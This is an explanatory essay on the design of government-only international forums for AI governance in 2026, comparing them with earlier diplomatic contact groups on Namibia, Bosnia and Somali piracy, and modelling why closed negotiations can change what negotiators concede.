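# Government-Only Forums on AI Governance: How They Are Designed and What Earlier Ones Achieved

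## What a government-only forum is, and which AI forums fit the description

A government-only forum is an international body whose members are all states or public authorities. Companies, civil-society groups and academics may advise it or sit in on some of its meetings, but they do not help decide what it agrees to. The usual alternative is a multistakeholder forum, in which some or all of them take part in their own right alongside governments. Governments have long used government-only forums for arms control, banking supervision and cyber security, and since 2023 they have set up several for artificial intelligence.

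In late September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Only the two governments are parties to that agreement, although private companies run many of the systems that an incident would involve. In Paris on 9 November, by contrast, the leaders of nine states and the heads of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, all signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The companies made commitments of their own in it, such as disclosing the known risks of their models and keeping a means of shutting those models down.

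### Seats, observers and consultation

A seat is the right to attend, to speak and to take part in agreeing the outcome. The last part matters most, and an attendance list is poor evidence of it. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that about fifty people joined the Paris meeting, including the US Treasury secretary, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and people from civil society. But the United States did not sign the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and all the signatories are governments or companies. Nine companies signed, but executives from only seven attended. Even a signature is only a rough guide to who took part in agreeing the outcome, because a signatory can accept a text it never helped to write. New signatories to the Paris declaration,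 which remains open, will do this.

An observer attends and may sometimes speak, but has no part in the decision. Consultation gives outsiders even less access, because they send evidence or comments and the members then deliberate without them. That makes four levels of access for outsiders.

1. Closed: outsiders have no formal way in. The US–China talks are at or near this level, and The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* listed the lack of private-sector involvement among the obstacles to their proposed alert system.
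2. Consultation: outsiders contribute from outside the room. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that governments support, works this way. Its reviewers include companies and civil-society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, but its chair has the final responsibility for the text.
3. Observer status: outsiders are in the room for some or all of the meeting, without a part in the decision.
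4. A seat: outsiders help to agree the outcome.

A forum is government-only if only governments hold seats, so the term covers a wide range, from secret talks between two governments to conferences that companies attend as observers. *UN AI Governance*, by the civil-society organisation Global Partners Digital, uses a similarly loose category. It calls a process "multilateral" if it is intergovernmental with limited participation by others. It separately rates how hard it is for civil society to take part in practice, which is sensible because a right to attend is of little use to a group that cannot get through registration or pay for the flight.

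The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings together all 193 UN member states, is hard to place on the scale. It counts as multistakeholder because companies, academics and civil-society groups attend in their own right, and Global Partners Digital also classes it that way, though it rates the forum only "partly open". But outsiders can't do the important part of taking part, which is negotiating a text, and neither can governments. The co-chairs, two ambassadors, write a summary instead.

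These distinctions may matter less than they appear to. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) argued that states keep the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out non-binding commitments, even in forums that describe themselves as multistakeholder. His evidence runs to mid-2025 and comes from public documents and his own observation of UN and other meetings. If he is right, giving a company a seat has more effect on whose views are heard than on who makes the decisions. The Paris declaration fits this view poorly, though, because several of its commitments can be carried out only by a developer.

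### Three hard cases

A forum can still be government-only when a government brings an engineer from an AI company as a technical adviser. The state holds the seat, and the engineer speaks only when the head of the delegation wants it, follows the government's instructions, and cannot block the text on the employer's behalf. The company may still learn a good deal that its competitors do not. If the engineer could speak for the company and hold up agreement in its name, the company would in effect have a seat, even if the engineer were officially a government adviser.

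The line between government and industry can blur when executives travel with a government delegation. Before President Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, the White House released a list of 16 business leaders who would travel with him. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was not on the list but boarded the presidential aircraft during a refuelling stop in Alaska, according to Fudan University. Travelling with the delegation gives an executive access to officials, which may be more useful than observer status, but does not by itself give them a part in any agreement.

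A public testing institute is harder to classify. An AI safety or security institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, and several governments now have one. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets early access to models through agreements with developers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026 and earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. It also describes a presidential order of June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. When such institutes meet one another, every member is a public authority, so the meeting fits the definition. But companies that are not present decide much of what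 the members can know.

The third case is a summit at which chief executives attend one session. In June 2026 France, as host of the G7 summit of large advanced economies, invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders in Évian. Tanner and colleagues called the invitation unprecedented. Under the definition used here, the executives were observers, because the leaders adopted the summit's nine declarations. The leaders also planned to give the follow-up work on financial stability and jobs to finance officials, regulators and cyber security experts, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The G7 therefore still counts as government-only, though the invitation was a visible step toward a mixed forum. It would not count if the executives had been asked to approve a declaration, as they were in Paris five months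 later.

### Types of body

Governments have several standard designs for working together without outsiders. One is the contact group, a small, informal set of states that coordinates policy on one problem, usually without a treaty or a secretariat. Its members largely choose themselves, so it can start quickly, but the states left out have no designated body to complain to.

The United Nations has two more formal designs. In a group of governmental experts (GGE), governments name experts to study an issue and report by consensus. The group adopts a text only if no member formally objects, so each member has a veto. Most of these groups have a limited number of seats. An open-ended working group (OEWG) is one that every UN member state may join. "Open-ended" refers to this open membership, not to how long the group lasts. It applies only to states, so NGOs may still be excluded from meetings.

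A treaty body gets its existence and powers from a treaty, and the states that have joined the treaty make up its membership. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, for example, provides for a Conference of the Parties. (In human-rights law the same phrase usually means a committee of independent experts, a different thing altogether.)

Many of the forums that matter for AI were not created by treaty. In *Organization without delegation*, Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal (2013) define an "informal intergovernmental organisation" as a body with an explicit shared purpose, recognised member states and regular meetings, but no formal founding agreement or independent secretariat. The G7 is an example. States that avoid delegation, which means handing authority to a standing staff, keep closer control of information and can move faster, but they give up some of the mechanisms that would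 hold them to their promises later. A contact group is even less formal and normally ends when the problem that prompted it does.

Some forums are also more informal than others. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen AI bodies and instruments from 0 to 5 on how formal they are, giving one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, a separate budget, voting rules and clear membership. The G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the network of testing institutes and the UN Global Dialogue each got 3. WAICO, which China proposed, got 1, but that score comes from a draft finished in June 2026, a month before 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organisation.

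The same study sorted the bodies by which states they admit. Some Western-led bodies screen members for shared values, while China has presented WAICO as open to any sovereign state. A body's openness to states is independent of its openness to outsiders such as companies. An open-ended working group can admit every government and still exclude companies, while the Paris declaration includes nine states and nine companies.

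Unofficial meetings of experts from different countries, known as track 2 talks, fall outside all of these types. When officials attend in a private capacity, diplomats call the talks "track 1.5". Both kinds of talks can prepare the ground for a government forum, but they cannot commit a government to anything.

### The main AI forums in December 2026

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The AI for Good Global Commission, set up by the UN's telecommunications agency (the ITU), includes both heads of state and company executives. The testing institutes meet as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The counts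 for Pax Silica, WAICO and the ITU commission come from Tanner and colleagues.

| Forum | Convenor | Members | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | The two governments | 2 states | No formal role announced |
| G7 | Rotating presidency (France in 2026) | 7 states, with the EU taking part | Guests at single sessions |
| Network of testing institutes | Member governments | 10 at launch, including the EU | No seat; companies supply models for testing |
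| Pax Silica | US State Department | 24 signatories | Business cooperation around summits; no seat |
| WAICO | China | 29 signatory states | Unclear |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | 193 states | Open to registered companies, civil society and academics; no negotiated text |
| Paris declaration | France | 9 states and 9 companies | Companies sign |
| AI for Good Global Commission | ITU | About 44 people | Executives are members |

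Governments can also issue a declaration without creating a body. In September 2026, Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries called for international control of frontier AI, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The United States and China, which make most of those systems, did not join the call.

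### What "shared understanding" can mean

Most of these forums cannot make binding rules. Their members often say they aim to build a shared understanding, meaning an agreed description of terms, risks or good practice that creates no legal duty. The phrase is sometimes an excuse for an empty communiqué, but it can also refer to quite specific outputs.

The most modest is a glossary. The US–China agreement shows why one might be needed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". These are the same dialogue, but President Trump prefers the newer term. This difference is harmless, but a difference over what counts as an "incident" would not be. Even when both sides use the same word, they may mean different things by it. Guey and colleagues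 recalled an earlier review of 84 AI ethics guidelines, in which apparent agreement on a few principles concealed wide disagreement about what they meant and how to apply them.

A risk list is the next step up. The Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report, Calls For Global Rules* described a think tank's list of four risks on which, it argued, governments broadly agree: cyber attacks, biological or chemical weapons, large-scale misinformation, and autonomous systems that humans may not be able to control. The Paris signatories singled out cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, but not misinformation. The omission may be an accident of drafting, or governments may find it harder to agree on misinformation because they differ over what speech to restrict.

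Governments can also compare their existing rules. The same think tank found that South Korea, China and some American lawmakers all use the amount of training computation to identify models that need more oversight, and it suggested 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations as a common reference point. Officials can check whether a model reaches that number, so it is far more usable than the Bletchley Declaration's description of frontier AI. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported that the declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed in 2023, describes frontier AI as any highly capable general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks. But a computation threshold will miss a dangerous model trained with less computation.

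A shared test method goes further because it lets one government use another's results. The network of testing institutes turned toward this work in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported that the G7's digital ministers agreed in October 2026 to consider common methods for assessing AI risks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) said that even the US–China dialogue was due to include an exchange of testing methods.

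An alert procedure requires the most from its members, who have to settle which events count, who contacts whom, how soon, and how much to reveal. They also have to keep someone available to respond to alerts, whereas a glossary needs no further action once governments have signed it. The Strategic Foresight Group proposed a deadline of about 72 hours for serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

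A risk-management framework combines several of these products into a set of steps for identifying, measuring, reducing and reporting the risks of an AI system. For example, to manage the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the developer first describes how that could happen and who might attempt it. It then tests how much the model helps, preferably with outside evaluators, and compares the result with a level fixed in advance. If the result is above that level, the developer adds safeguards, restricts access or holds the model back. After release, it watches for misuse and for abilities that the tests missed, and reports serious incidents. A framework also has to name the people responsible for each step, give someone the authority to shut the system down, and protect employees who raise concerns. The Paris signatories included most of these elements in their declaration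 but did not fix any level of risk at which a developer must stop.

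## Who convenes the group and which states sit in it

What a forum produces, whether a glossary or a working alert procedure, depends partly on choices made before the first meeting. A government or an international official has to convene the group, set its task and duration, choose its members, decide whether ministers or experts will attend, and find a chair and staff. Informal groups often write little of this down. Whitfield (2025), in *Minilateral Mechanisms for Peacemaking in a Multipolar World*, drew on interviews with about 75 current and former officials and found that some groups have written terms of reference, while others leave no public trace of their work.

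Diplomats have used such groups mostly to end wars, so most of the evidence about them comes from peacemaking. That evidence applies only partly to AI, because a peacemaking group tries to influence warring parties that are usually outside it, while an AI forum mostly tries to change what its own members and their companies do.

### Convenor and mandate

The convenor often picks members to suit a purpose. In 1990 Álvaro de Soto, who was mediating in El Salvador's civil war for the UN Secretary-General, formed a group of "friends" made up of Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Venezuela. The rebels worried that the United States dominated the Security Council, so they found it easier to trust a group that didn't include the Americans. The United States joined later, when the parties were carrying out the 1992 peace agreement. Whitfield recounts that de Soto compared himself to "a very authoritarian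 conductor" and that other mediators soon copied his design. A group of states can also convene itself, but then nobody above the members can settle disputes between them.

A self-appointed group has no authority over anyone else. Prantl (2005), in *Informal Groups of States and the UN Security Council*, argued that governments get around this by having informal groups work out a solution and the Security Council then give it legitimacy. He described the groups as offering "exit" from the Council's structural constraints and "voice" for states with a stake in the conflict. His later book, *The UN Security Council and Informal Groups of States*, followed this pattern through Namibia, El Salvador and Kosovo and concluded that such groups let the UN adapt without formally changing its constitution.

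AI governance has no obvious equivalent of the Council. The UN Global Dialogue does not negotiate texts, so a small group with a good draft would have to take it to the General Assembly or the G20 (a group of large economies), or persuade other governments one at a time.

A mandate also needs limits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommended that the summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 concentrate on the most advanced AI systems, which no other forum had as its main subject. It attributed part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on ozone-depleting chemicals, to the agreement's clear scope. By contrast, the organisers of the third summit, in Paris, added tracks on subjects such as the future of work and culture. A wider agenda gives more countries a reason to come, but it also brings in companies and disputes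 that have little to do with frontier AI.

### Duration, rank and staff

Contact groups tend to last as long as their members find them useful, even though they may have stopped being useful to anyone else. The group of friends of Western Sahara, a disputed territory that Morocco claims, tightly controlled drafts in the Security Council for years while some members, especially France, backed Morocco's position. Whitfield thought this contributed to the stalemate. A fixed term would at least have required the members to justify continuing the group. For the AI summits, Velasco and colleagues proposed a yearly meeting with technical and ministerial meetings in between, because a year is a long time in AI development.

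Rank matters because leaders can commit their governments but don't have time for detailed work such as comparing test methods. Groups that meet at several levels can do some of both, and Whitfield found them especially influential. The Bletchley summit was a simple version, in which ministers agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day and a smaller group of leaders agreed a further statement on safety testing on the second. The Seoul summit repeated this format in 2024. Velasco and colleagues warned that sending people of different ranks, such as a president from one country and a junior official from another, can cause tension, and suggested that hosts set clear expectations in advance.

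The choice of chair and secretariat affects how much knowledge carries over from one host to the next. In the lightest arrangement, the host does nearly everything, and much knowledge is lost when the next host takes over. A permanent secretariat solves that problem but costs money, takes time to negotiate, and may make some members suspicious of whoever houses it. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies that houses one existing AI partnership. Velasco and colleagues preferred a small core team that stays on from summit to summit, with extra staff from each host. The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika", and members would choose hosts two years ahead from competing bids, rotating between regions where they could.

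This is sensible, but probably more institutional structure than the summits could have supported at the time. The same paper acknowledges that political will is the harder problem, and that hosts put so much effort into the early summits partly because they could shape them to their liking.

### Choosing the members

Governments use four main rules for choosing members, often in combination. One is capability, which means including the states that can change the outcome. Moisés Naím, who popularised the word "minilateralism" in 2009, called for a "magic number" of members, the smallest number of countries that would have the largest possible effect on a problem. For frontier AI, a strict reading might limit the group to the United States and China.

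Another rule is to admit the states that are willing to join. These states already agree with the aim, so they can write a text quickly, but the states whose conduct matters most may stay away. A British government statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026) describes one such meeting, of "like-minded ministers" on AI safety, which Canada's AI minister convened on 18 September 2026.

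A third rule is to choose states by region. This brings in neighbours who know the problem or will live with the result, and UN expert groups also use it to spread their limited seats around the world. The last rule is invitation by the host, which is how the AI summits began. It's quick, but the list can change from one meeting to the next, and states that aren't invited may suspect favouritism. The G7 avoids these problems by fixing its membership, although its host still chooses the guests.

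Whitfield (2010), in *Working with Groups of Friends*, reported that UN groups usually combined these rules, mixing permanent members of the Security Council with interested neighbours and a few medium-sized donors, whom diplomats call "helpful fixers". She added that every member must want a settlement more than it wants anything else from the conflict, and no membership rule can guarantee that. For AI, each state would have to want working safety rules more than it wants its own developers to stay ahead, and few of the states with leading developers would clearly meet that condition.

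The same handbook warned against assuming that a group caused whatever followed it, because a peace process depends on so many other things. This warning applies to the next three cases, in which diplomats formed groups of very different sizes.

### Namibia

In the 1970s South Africa still ruled Namibia, then known as South West Africa, against the UN's wishes. In April 1977 the United States, Britain, France, Canada and West Germany began working together to negotiate its independence. All five sat on the Security Council at the time, which explains the group's membership better than any theory of ideal size. *Ad hoc multilateral diplomacy* (Karns, 1987) described this "Contact Group" as a mediating team that worked closely with the UN but had no formal link to it.

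The five negotiated with South Africa and with SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement. SWAPO had little trust in Western governments, so the "frontline states", a group of nearby African countries that included Angola, Tanzania and Zambia, acted as go-betweens. By 1978 the five had basic agreement on a plan for UN-supervised elections to an assembly that would write a constitution. The Security Council approved the plan in Resolution 435 on 29 September 1978. The five drafted the plan and the Council gave it legitimacy, which makes this the clearest example of Prantl's division of labour.

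Very little then happened for a decade. The group stopped functioning actively in mid-1982. The UN mission that the resolution had created operated in Namibia only in 1989 and 1990, according to the Commonwealth Oral History Project, and the country became independent in March 1990. A 1988 agreement between Angola, Cuba and South Africa unblocked the plan. American mediators brokered it as the Cold War eased, and it linked Namibian independence to the departure of Cuban troops from Angola. A glossary of the UN operation, *List of acronyms and names of vital actors*, credits a different group of five with letting the settlement go ahead: Angola, Cuba, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States, the only state in both groups.

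The Contact Group deserves credit for the plan, which was still usable eleven years later, and much less for independence itself. Its members were well placed to write a text the Council would accept, but those other than the United States had little influence over the Cuban soldiers in Angola.

### Bosnia

The Bosnian group of 1994 consisted of the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany, with Italy joining later. Several mediators had been pursuing conflicting efforts to end the war, and the five powers wanted a single policy. They worked independently of the Security Council. Whitfield considered the group perhaps the closest modern equivalent to the "concerts" in which the great powers of nineteenth-century Europe managed crises together.

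They agreed on a map among themselves and then pressed the warring parties to accept it. The map of July 1994 gave 51% of Bosnia to a federation of Bosniaks and Croats and 49% to the Bosnian Serbs, who then held about 70%. The Bosnian Serb leadership rejected the map. The war went on for more than another year, during which Bosnian Serb forces massacred thousands of Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica.

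In November 1995 the parties accepted a 51–49 division at Dayton, Ohio. By then NATO had bombed Bosnian Serb positions, and Croatian and Bosnian government offensives had taken back so much land that the Serbs held only about half the country. The Contact Group convened the Dayton talks, but the United States led them. The formula came from the group, and the great powers' earlier agreement on it probably saved time at Dayton, but military force and American pressure did more to get the parties to sign.

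A small group can also break up quickly when its members fall out. During the Kosovo crisis in 1999, the group's Western members carried on as the "Quint", without Russia.

### Somali piracy

The Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia began work in January 2009, after the Security Council encouraged states to set up a way to cooperate against pirates in the Gulf of Aden and the Indian Ocean. About two dozen states came to the first meeting. Because the group was open to almost any state or organisation with something to contribute, it eventually grew to more than sixty participants.

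A body of that size could not have negotiated much in plenary, so it divided the work among smaller groups on matters such as naval coordination, the prosecution of captured pirates, the protection of ships, and the financing of the attacks. Shipping associations took part alongside governments, especially in the work on protecting ships. They had to be involved because governments cannot put up razor wire or follow the recommended route for merchant crews.

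The attacks peaked around 2011, and pirates did not hijack another large commercial ship between 2012 and early 2017. The group's share of this success is hard to isolate because, in the same few years, warships patrolled the area, shipowners hired armed guards and hardened their vessels, courts in the region tried pirates, and conditions on the Somali coast changed. The navies also had their own channel for coordinating daily patrols. The best argument for the group's influence is that it helped governments and shipowners divide up the work, particularly on legal questions that no navy could settle alone.

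The counter-piracy group had a major advantage over any AI forum because no participating government wanted the pirates to succeed. Governments competing for a lead in AI will find it much harder to share information with sixty others.

### The arithmetic of size

A group with n members contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. A group of 5, the size of the Namibia and original Bosnia groups, has 10 pairs. A group of 15 has 105, and a group of 66, about the size the piracy group reached, has 2,145. From the smallest of these groups to the largest, membership rises about thirteenfold and the number of pairs rises more than two hundredfold.

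A group of 66 states contains 2,145 pairs, and a dispute or private bargain could arise in any of them. Members of a large group can therefore be expected to know less about each other's real positions. But the number of pairs is a poor measure of how hard it will be for the group to agree. A chair can sound out every delegation separately in 66 conversations, and if the states form five blocs that each take a single position, only 10 pairs remain.

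The count also treats all pairs of states alike, although some find it harder to agree than others. An April 2025 conference in London failed to set up a contact group for the war in Sudan because Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could not agree on the wording of a communiqué, according to Whitfield. Those three states form only three pairs. The US–China dialogue on AI has only one pair, but it may be the most difficult.

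The risk of a veto is a more direct reason for keeping a group small. If a text needs everyone's consent and each member has an independent 2% chance of refusing it, five members will all agree about 90% of the time, fifteen about 74% and sixty-six about 26%. Real governments watch each other rather than deciding independently, and one that finds itself alone may give way, so these figures only illustrate how the risk grows as members are added.

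Convenors often put a small group inside a larger one. In 1999 Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Britain and the United States formed a confidential core group on East Timor within a support group of more than twenty members. The five took a leading role in the response to the violence after the territory's vote on its future, and continued to steer the Security Council's work on East Timor for some years. Whitfield recommended such tiers to balance inclusion with effectiveness, though she also advised that in some cases it is best not to form a group.

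### Breadth and depth in 2026

Governments that start an AI forum must choose between breadth (how many of the important states take part) and depth (how much the text would require them to change). Three initiatives in 2026 have handled this choice differently.

Finland and Norway chose to work with whichever states were willing. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, they launched a statement with three demands. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists them. The first is that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. The second is that governments coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise. The third is that UN member states explore a new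 international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders signed the statement at its launch, two of them from Finland. Support extended beyond Europe, with the leaders of Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore signing alongside Germany's. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that Britain, France, the United States and China did not sign. The statement does not bind anyone, create an agency or specify the thresholds.

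Few of the signatories have a leading AI developer on their territory. Their demand for mandatory testing falls mainly on companies under other governments' jurisdiction, so it is easy for them to support but difficult to enforce. The statement may still be useful. It remains open to new signatories, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it, The Straits Times reported. It also gives negotiators in any later talks a list of states that have publicly accepted the idea of an international institution.

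The G20 took the opposite approach a few weeks earlier. At a technology meeting in North Carolina, every member, including China and Russia, endorsed American guidelines called the Carolina Principles, according to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Business Standard reported that the principles call for sector-specific rules, discourage new regulatory bodies for AI, and ask governments to work closely with companies in vetting new technologies and to weigh the drawbacks of delay. The principles are non-binding, and G20 leaders are due to adopt them formally at their summit in Florida in December 2026.

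Getting the United States, China, Russia and the European Union to back any AI text is an achievement. It was probably easier because this one mostly asks governments to hold back, and a government can comply with a request not to create a new regulator by doing nothing. The setting also favoured industry. Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI attended the meeting and supported the call for light regulation.

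Australia, Canada and Germany belong to the G20 and also signed the Finnish–Norwegian statement. The two texts are in tension, though they do not strictly contradict each other, since a country could avoid setting up a new regulator at home while supporting a new institution abroad. A government that can sign both within a month has not committed itself to much.

Britain wants the G20 countries to adopt something closer to the Finnish and Norwegian demands. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 summit that Britain will host on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four safeguards: human control over AI systems, with the ability to intervene; developer openness about risks and incidents; independent assessment of how companies manage those risks; and public benefit from the technology.

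The G20 works by agreement, so President Trump's refusal is an obstacle. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that in September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme of control for AI, a few hours before Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" in the same hall. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said that Britain's AI Security Institute has special access to American models, which partly explains why the government wants to stay aligned with Washington. He still thought Britain should have signed the Finnish–Norwegian statement.

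Officials in London seem to know that they may have to settle for less. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a report by Politico, described a two-stage plan. Britain would begin with technical standards, many of them already under discussion, that companies could largely oversee themselves. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. One person close to the discussions suggested something like a "coalition of the willing", which would return Britain to the membership rule that Finland and Norway used.

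The timetable is also awkward. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate for British prime ministers at the G20, expected officials to settle the outline of a deal in meetings between December and March. Yet one Labour MP said that the Chinese and American governments had no idea what Britain wanted. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.

### A core group for advanced AI

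In a memo written before the February 2025 Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed dividing the AI summits into two tracks to achieve both breadth and depth. Track 1 would be a core group on the governance of advanced AI, which would address cross-border risks and work to make national rules more compatible. Track 2 would let a much larger set of countries discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The core group would control its own agenda and choose the host of each summit, and the host would set the agenda for Track 2.

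The memo suggests criteria for membership of the core group, such as national AI capability, legal authority over the companies that develop the most advanced systems, a concentration of expert talent, and existing or planned regulation. It names 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. A group of that size would have 120 pairs of members, far more than the Namibia or Bosnia groups had.

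The criteria are loose enough to justify including nearly any wealthy country, since a state might qualify through its regulations alone. The group would be much smaller if it strictly applied the test of authority over leading developers. The longer list makes sense if the core group also needs states that can mediate or supply expertise, but then it is hard to see why Spain qualifies and Brazil does not.

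Under the proposal, the leading AI companies would also take part, because they build the systems and know things about them that governments do not. They would have to carry out much of what the group agreed, and might do so more willingly if they had taken part in the discussions. There are also only a handful of them, which makes choosing participants easier than in most industries. The Seoul summit offers some support for including them, since companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, made joint safety commitments there and promised to present their risk-management frameworks in Paris.

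The memo acknowledges that a summit without companies affirms the stronger role of the state, though the discussion may lose technical depth and practical effect. It leaves the companies' status unsettled, proposing to add them to Track 1 but then suggesting observer status if only countries can be members. Only observer status would keep the core group government-only. Two of the memo's thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would presumably be among the companies invited. That is no reason to dismiss the argument for including companies, especially as the piracy group had good practical reasons for working with shipowners. However, the memo doesn't explain why civil-society groups should not have the same access to Track 1.

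Velasco and colleagues describe the usual complaint from states left out of such groups, that "a small club of rich countries" is making decisions for everyone else. Their own list includes India and China but no country from Africa or Latin America, although Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile all took part at Bletchley. People in those countries will also use AI systems and suffer from any accidents.

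The memo replies that a smaller group is more likely to produce results, that poorer countries already have a voice on wider AI questions at the UN and elsewhere, and that Track 2 would be open to many more of them. It also recommends regular contact with the UN and a periodic review of the membership criteria. This answers only part of the complaint, because the excluded states could discuss AI's benefits in Track 2 but only the core group would negotiate over its dangers. The core group would also have a say in which countries joined Track 2.

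The Namibian talks suggest a better reply to states left out of a small group. The frontline states did not belong to the Contact Group, but without their help its five members could not have reached a plan that SWAPO might accept. An AI core group could give outside states similar influence over the result by showing them its drafts early and taking the final text to a body where they can reject it.

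## What closed meetings do to the discussion

A small group that shows its drafts to outsiders early gives up some control over who learns what each government has offered. Many diplomats would rather keep meetings closed until they have a text. They argue that officials will admit weaknesses, suggest concessions and share sensitive findings only if what they say stays confidential.

### The argument, premise by premise

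The argument needs four things to be true.

1. In public, officials hold back things that the group needs to hear.
2. They do so because of the public, and not because of the other governments at the table.
3. A closed meeting actually keeps their words private.
4. The extra candour improves the outcome by more than the loss of scrutiny worsens it.

Officials probably hold things back in public. If the head of a testing institute announces that her staff cannot properly test a new model, she embarrasses her minister and may help attackers. A concession is also hard to withdraw once the press has reported it, so a careful negotiator won't mention it until late in the talks.

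Officials are often more worried about what other governments will hear than about what the public will. An American official with evidence that an American model can break into power grids might tell a British colleague but probably wouldn't tell a Chinese one, and excluding journalists and campaigners doesn't change that. Closed meetings should therefore help most among governments that trust each other but are nervous of their own voters, press or companies. They should also do more to help governments make concessions than to help them share secrets.

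Whether the candour justifies closing a meeting depends partly on who is left out. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, accepts that states settle more easily in private but argues that privacy also lets them make deals that disadvantage other states. Two AI powers could similarly agree to warn each other about a dangerous flaw but not the countries whose hospitals run the same model. *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, by Agranov and Tergiman, reports a laboratory game in which players who had to compete for favour used private channels to make back-room deals. When the experimenters made all communication public, the players competed less and divided the gains more equally.

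### Why a watched negotiator takes a hard line

The political scientist David Stasavage modeled the case for secrecy in *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004). In his model, a public sends a representative to bargain for it but cannot be sure that the representative shares its interests. The public sees the representative's positions if the meeting is open, but only the result if it is closed. The representative cares about both the result and looking loyal, and these aims can conflict in an open meeting.

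A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. A delegate must decide whether to let foreign inspectors see her country's test results. The other side is either flexible and will sign without this concession, or firm and will walk out if it doesn't get it. Both are equally likely. The delegate knows which it is, but her voters don't. The table gives the value of each outcome to those voters.

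| Other side | She concedes | She holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 6 | 10 |
| Firm | 6 | 0 (no deal) |

A loyal delegate who thought only of her voters would hold out against a flexible opponent and concede to a firm one, for an average of 8.

Now suppose voters think there is a 70% chance that she is loyal and a 30% chance that she secretly favours the other side. If she does favour the other side, she always concedes. She values her reputation with voters at 15 points times the probability they assign to her being loyal.

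If the meeting is open and voters see her concede, they know she is either a loyal delegate facing a firm opponent (70% × 50% = 35%) or a disloyal one (30%). The probability that she is loyal drops to 35/65, or about 54%. If she holds out, it rises to 100%, because a disloyal delegate never does that. Against a firm opponent, conceding gives her 6 + 8.1 = 14.1 points, while holding out wrecks the deal and gives her 0 + 15 = 15. So she holds out, although she is loyal and knows that her voters would be better off with the deal. Once voters expect loyal delegates to do this, a concession becomes even stronger evidence of disloyalty. The voters' average result from a loyal delegate falls from 8 to 5.

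When a meeting is closed, voters learn only whether the delegates reached a deal. Loyal and disloyal delegates both reach deals, so a deal leaves the voters' estimate that their delegate is loyal at 70%. Conceding to a firm opponent now gives the delegate 6 + 10.5 = 16.5, while a breakdown would give her at most 15, even if voters took it as proof of loyalty. She therefore concedes, and the average goes back to 8.

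The drawback is that a disloyal delegate also concedes to flexible opponents, losing 4 points each time, and voters never find out. In an open meeting, they would have known whom to replace. Secrecy therefore works better when the public has good reason to trust its negotiators, and an official who hopes to work for an AI company next year may not deserve that trust.

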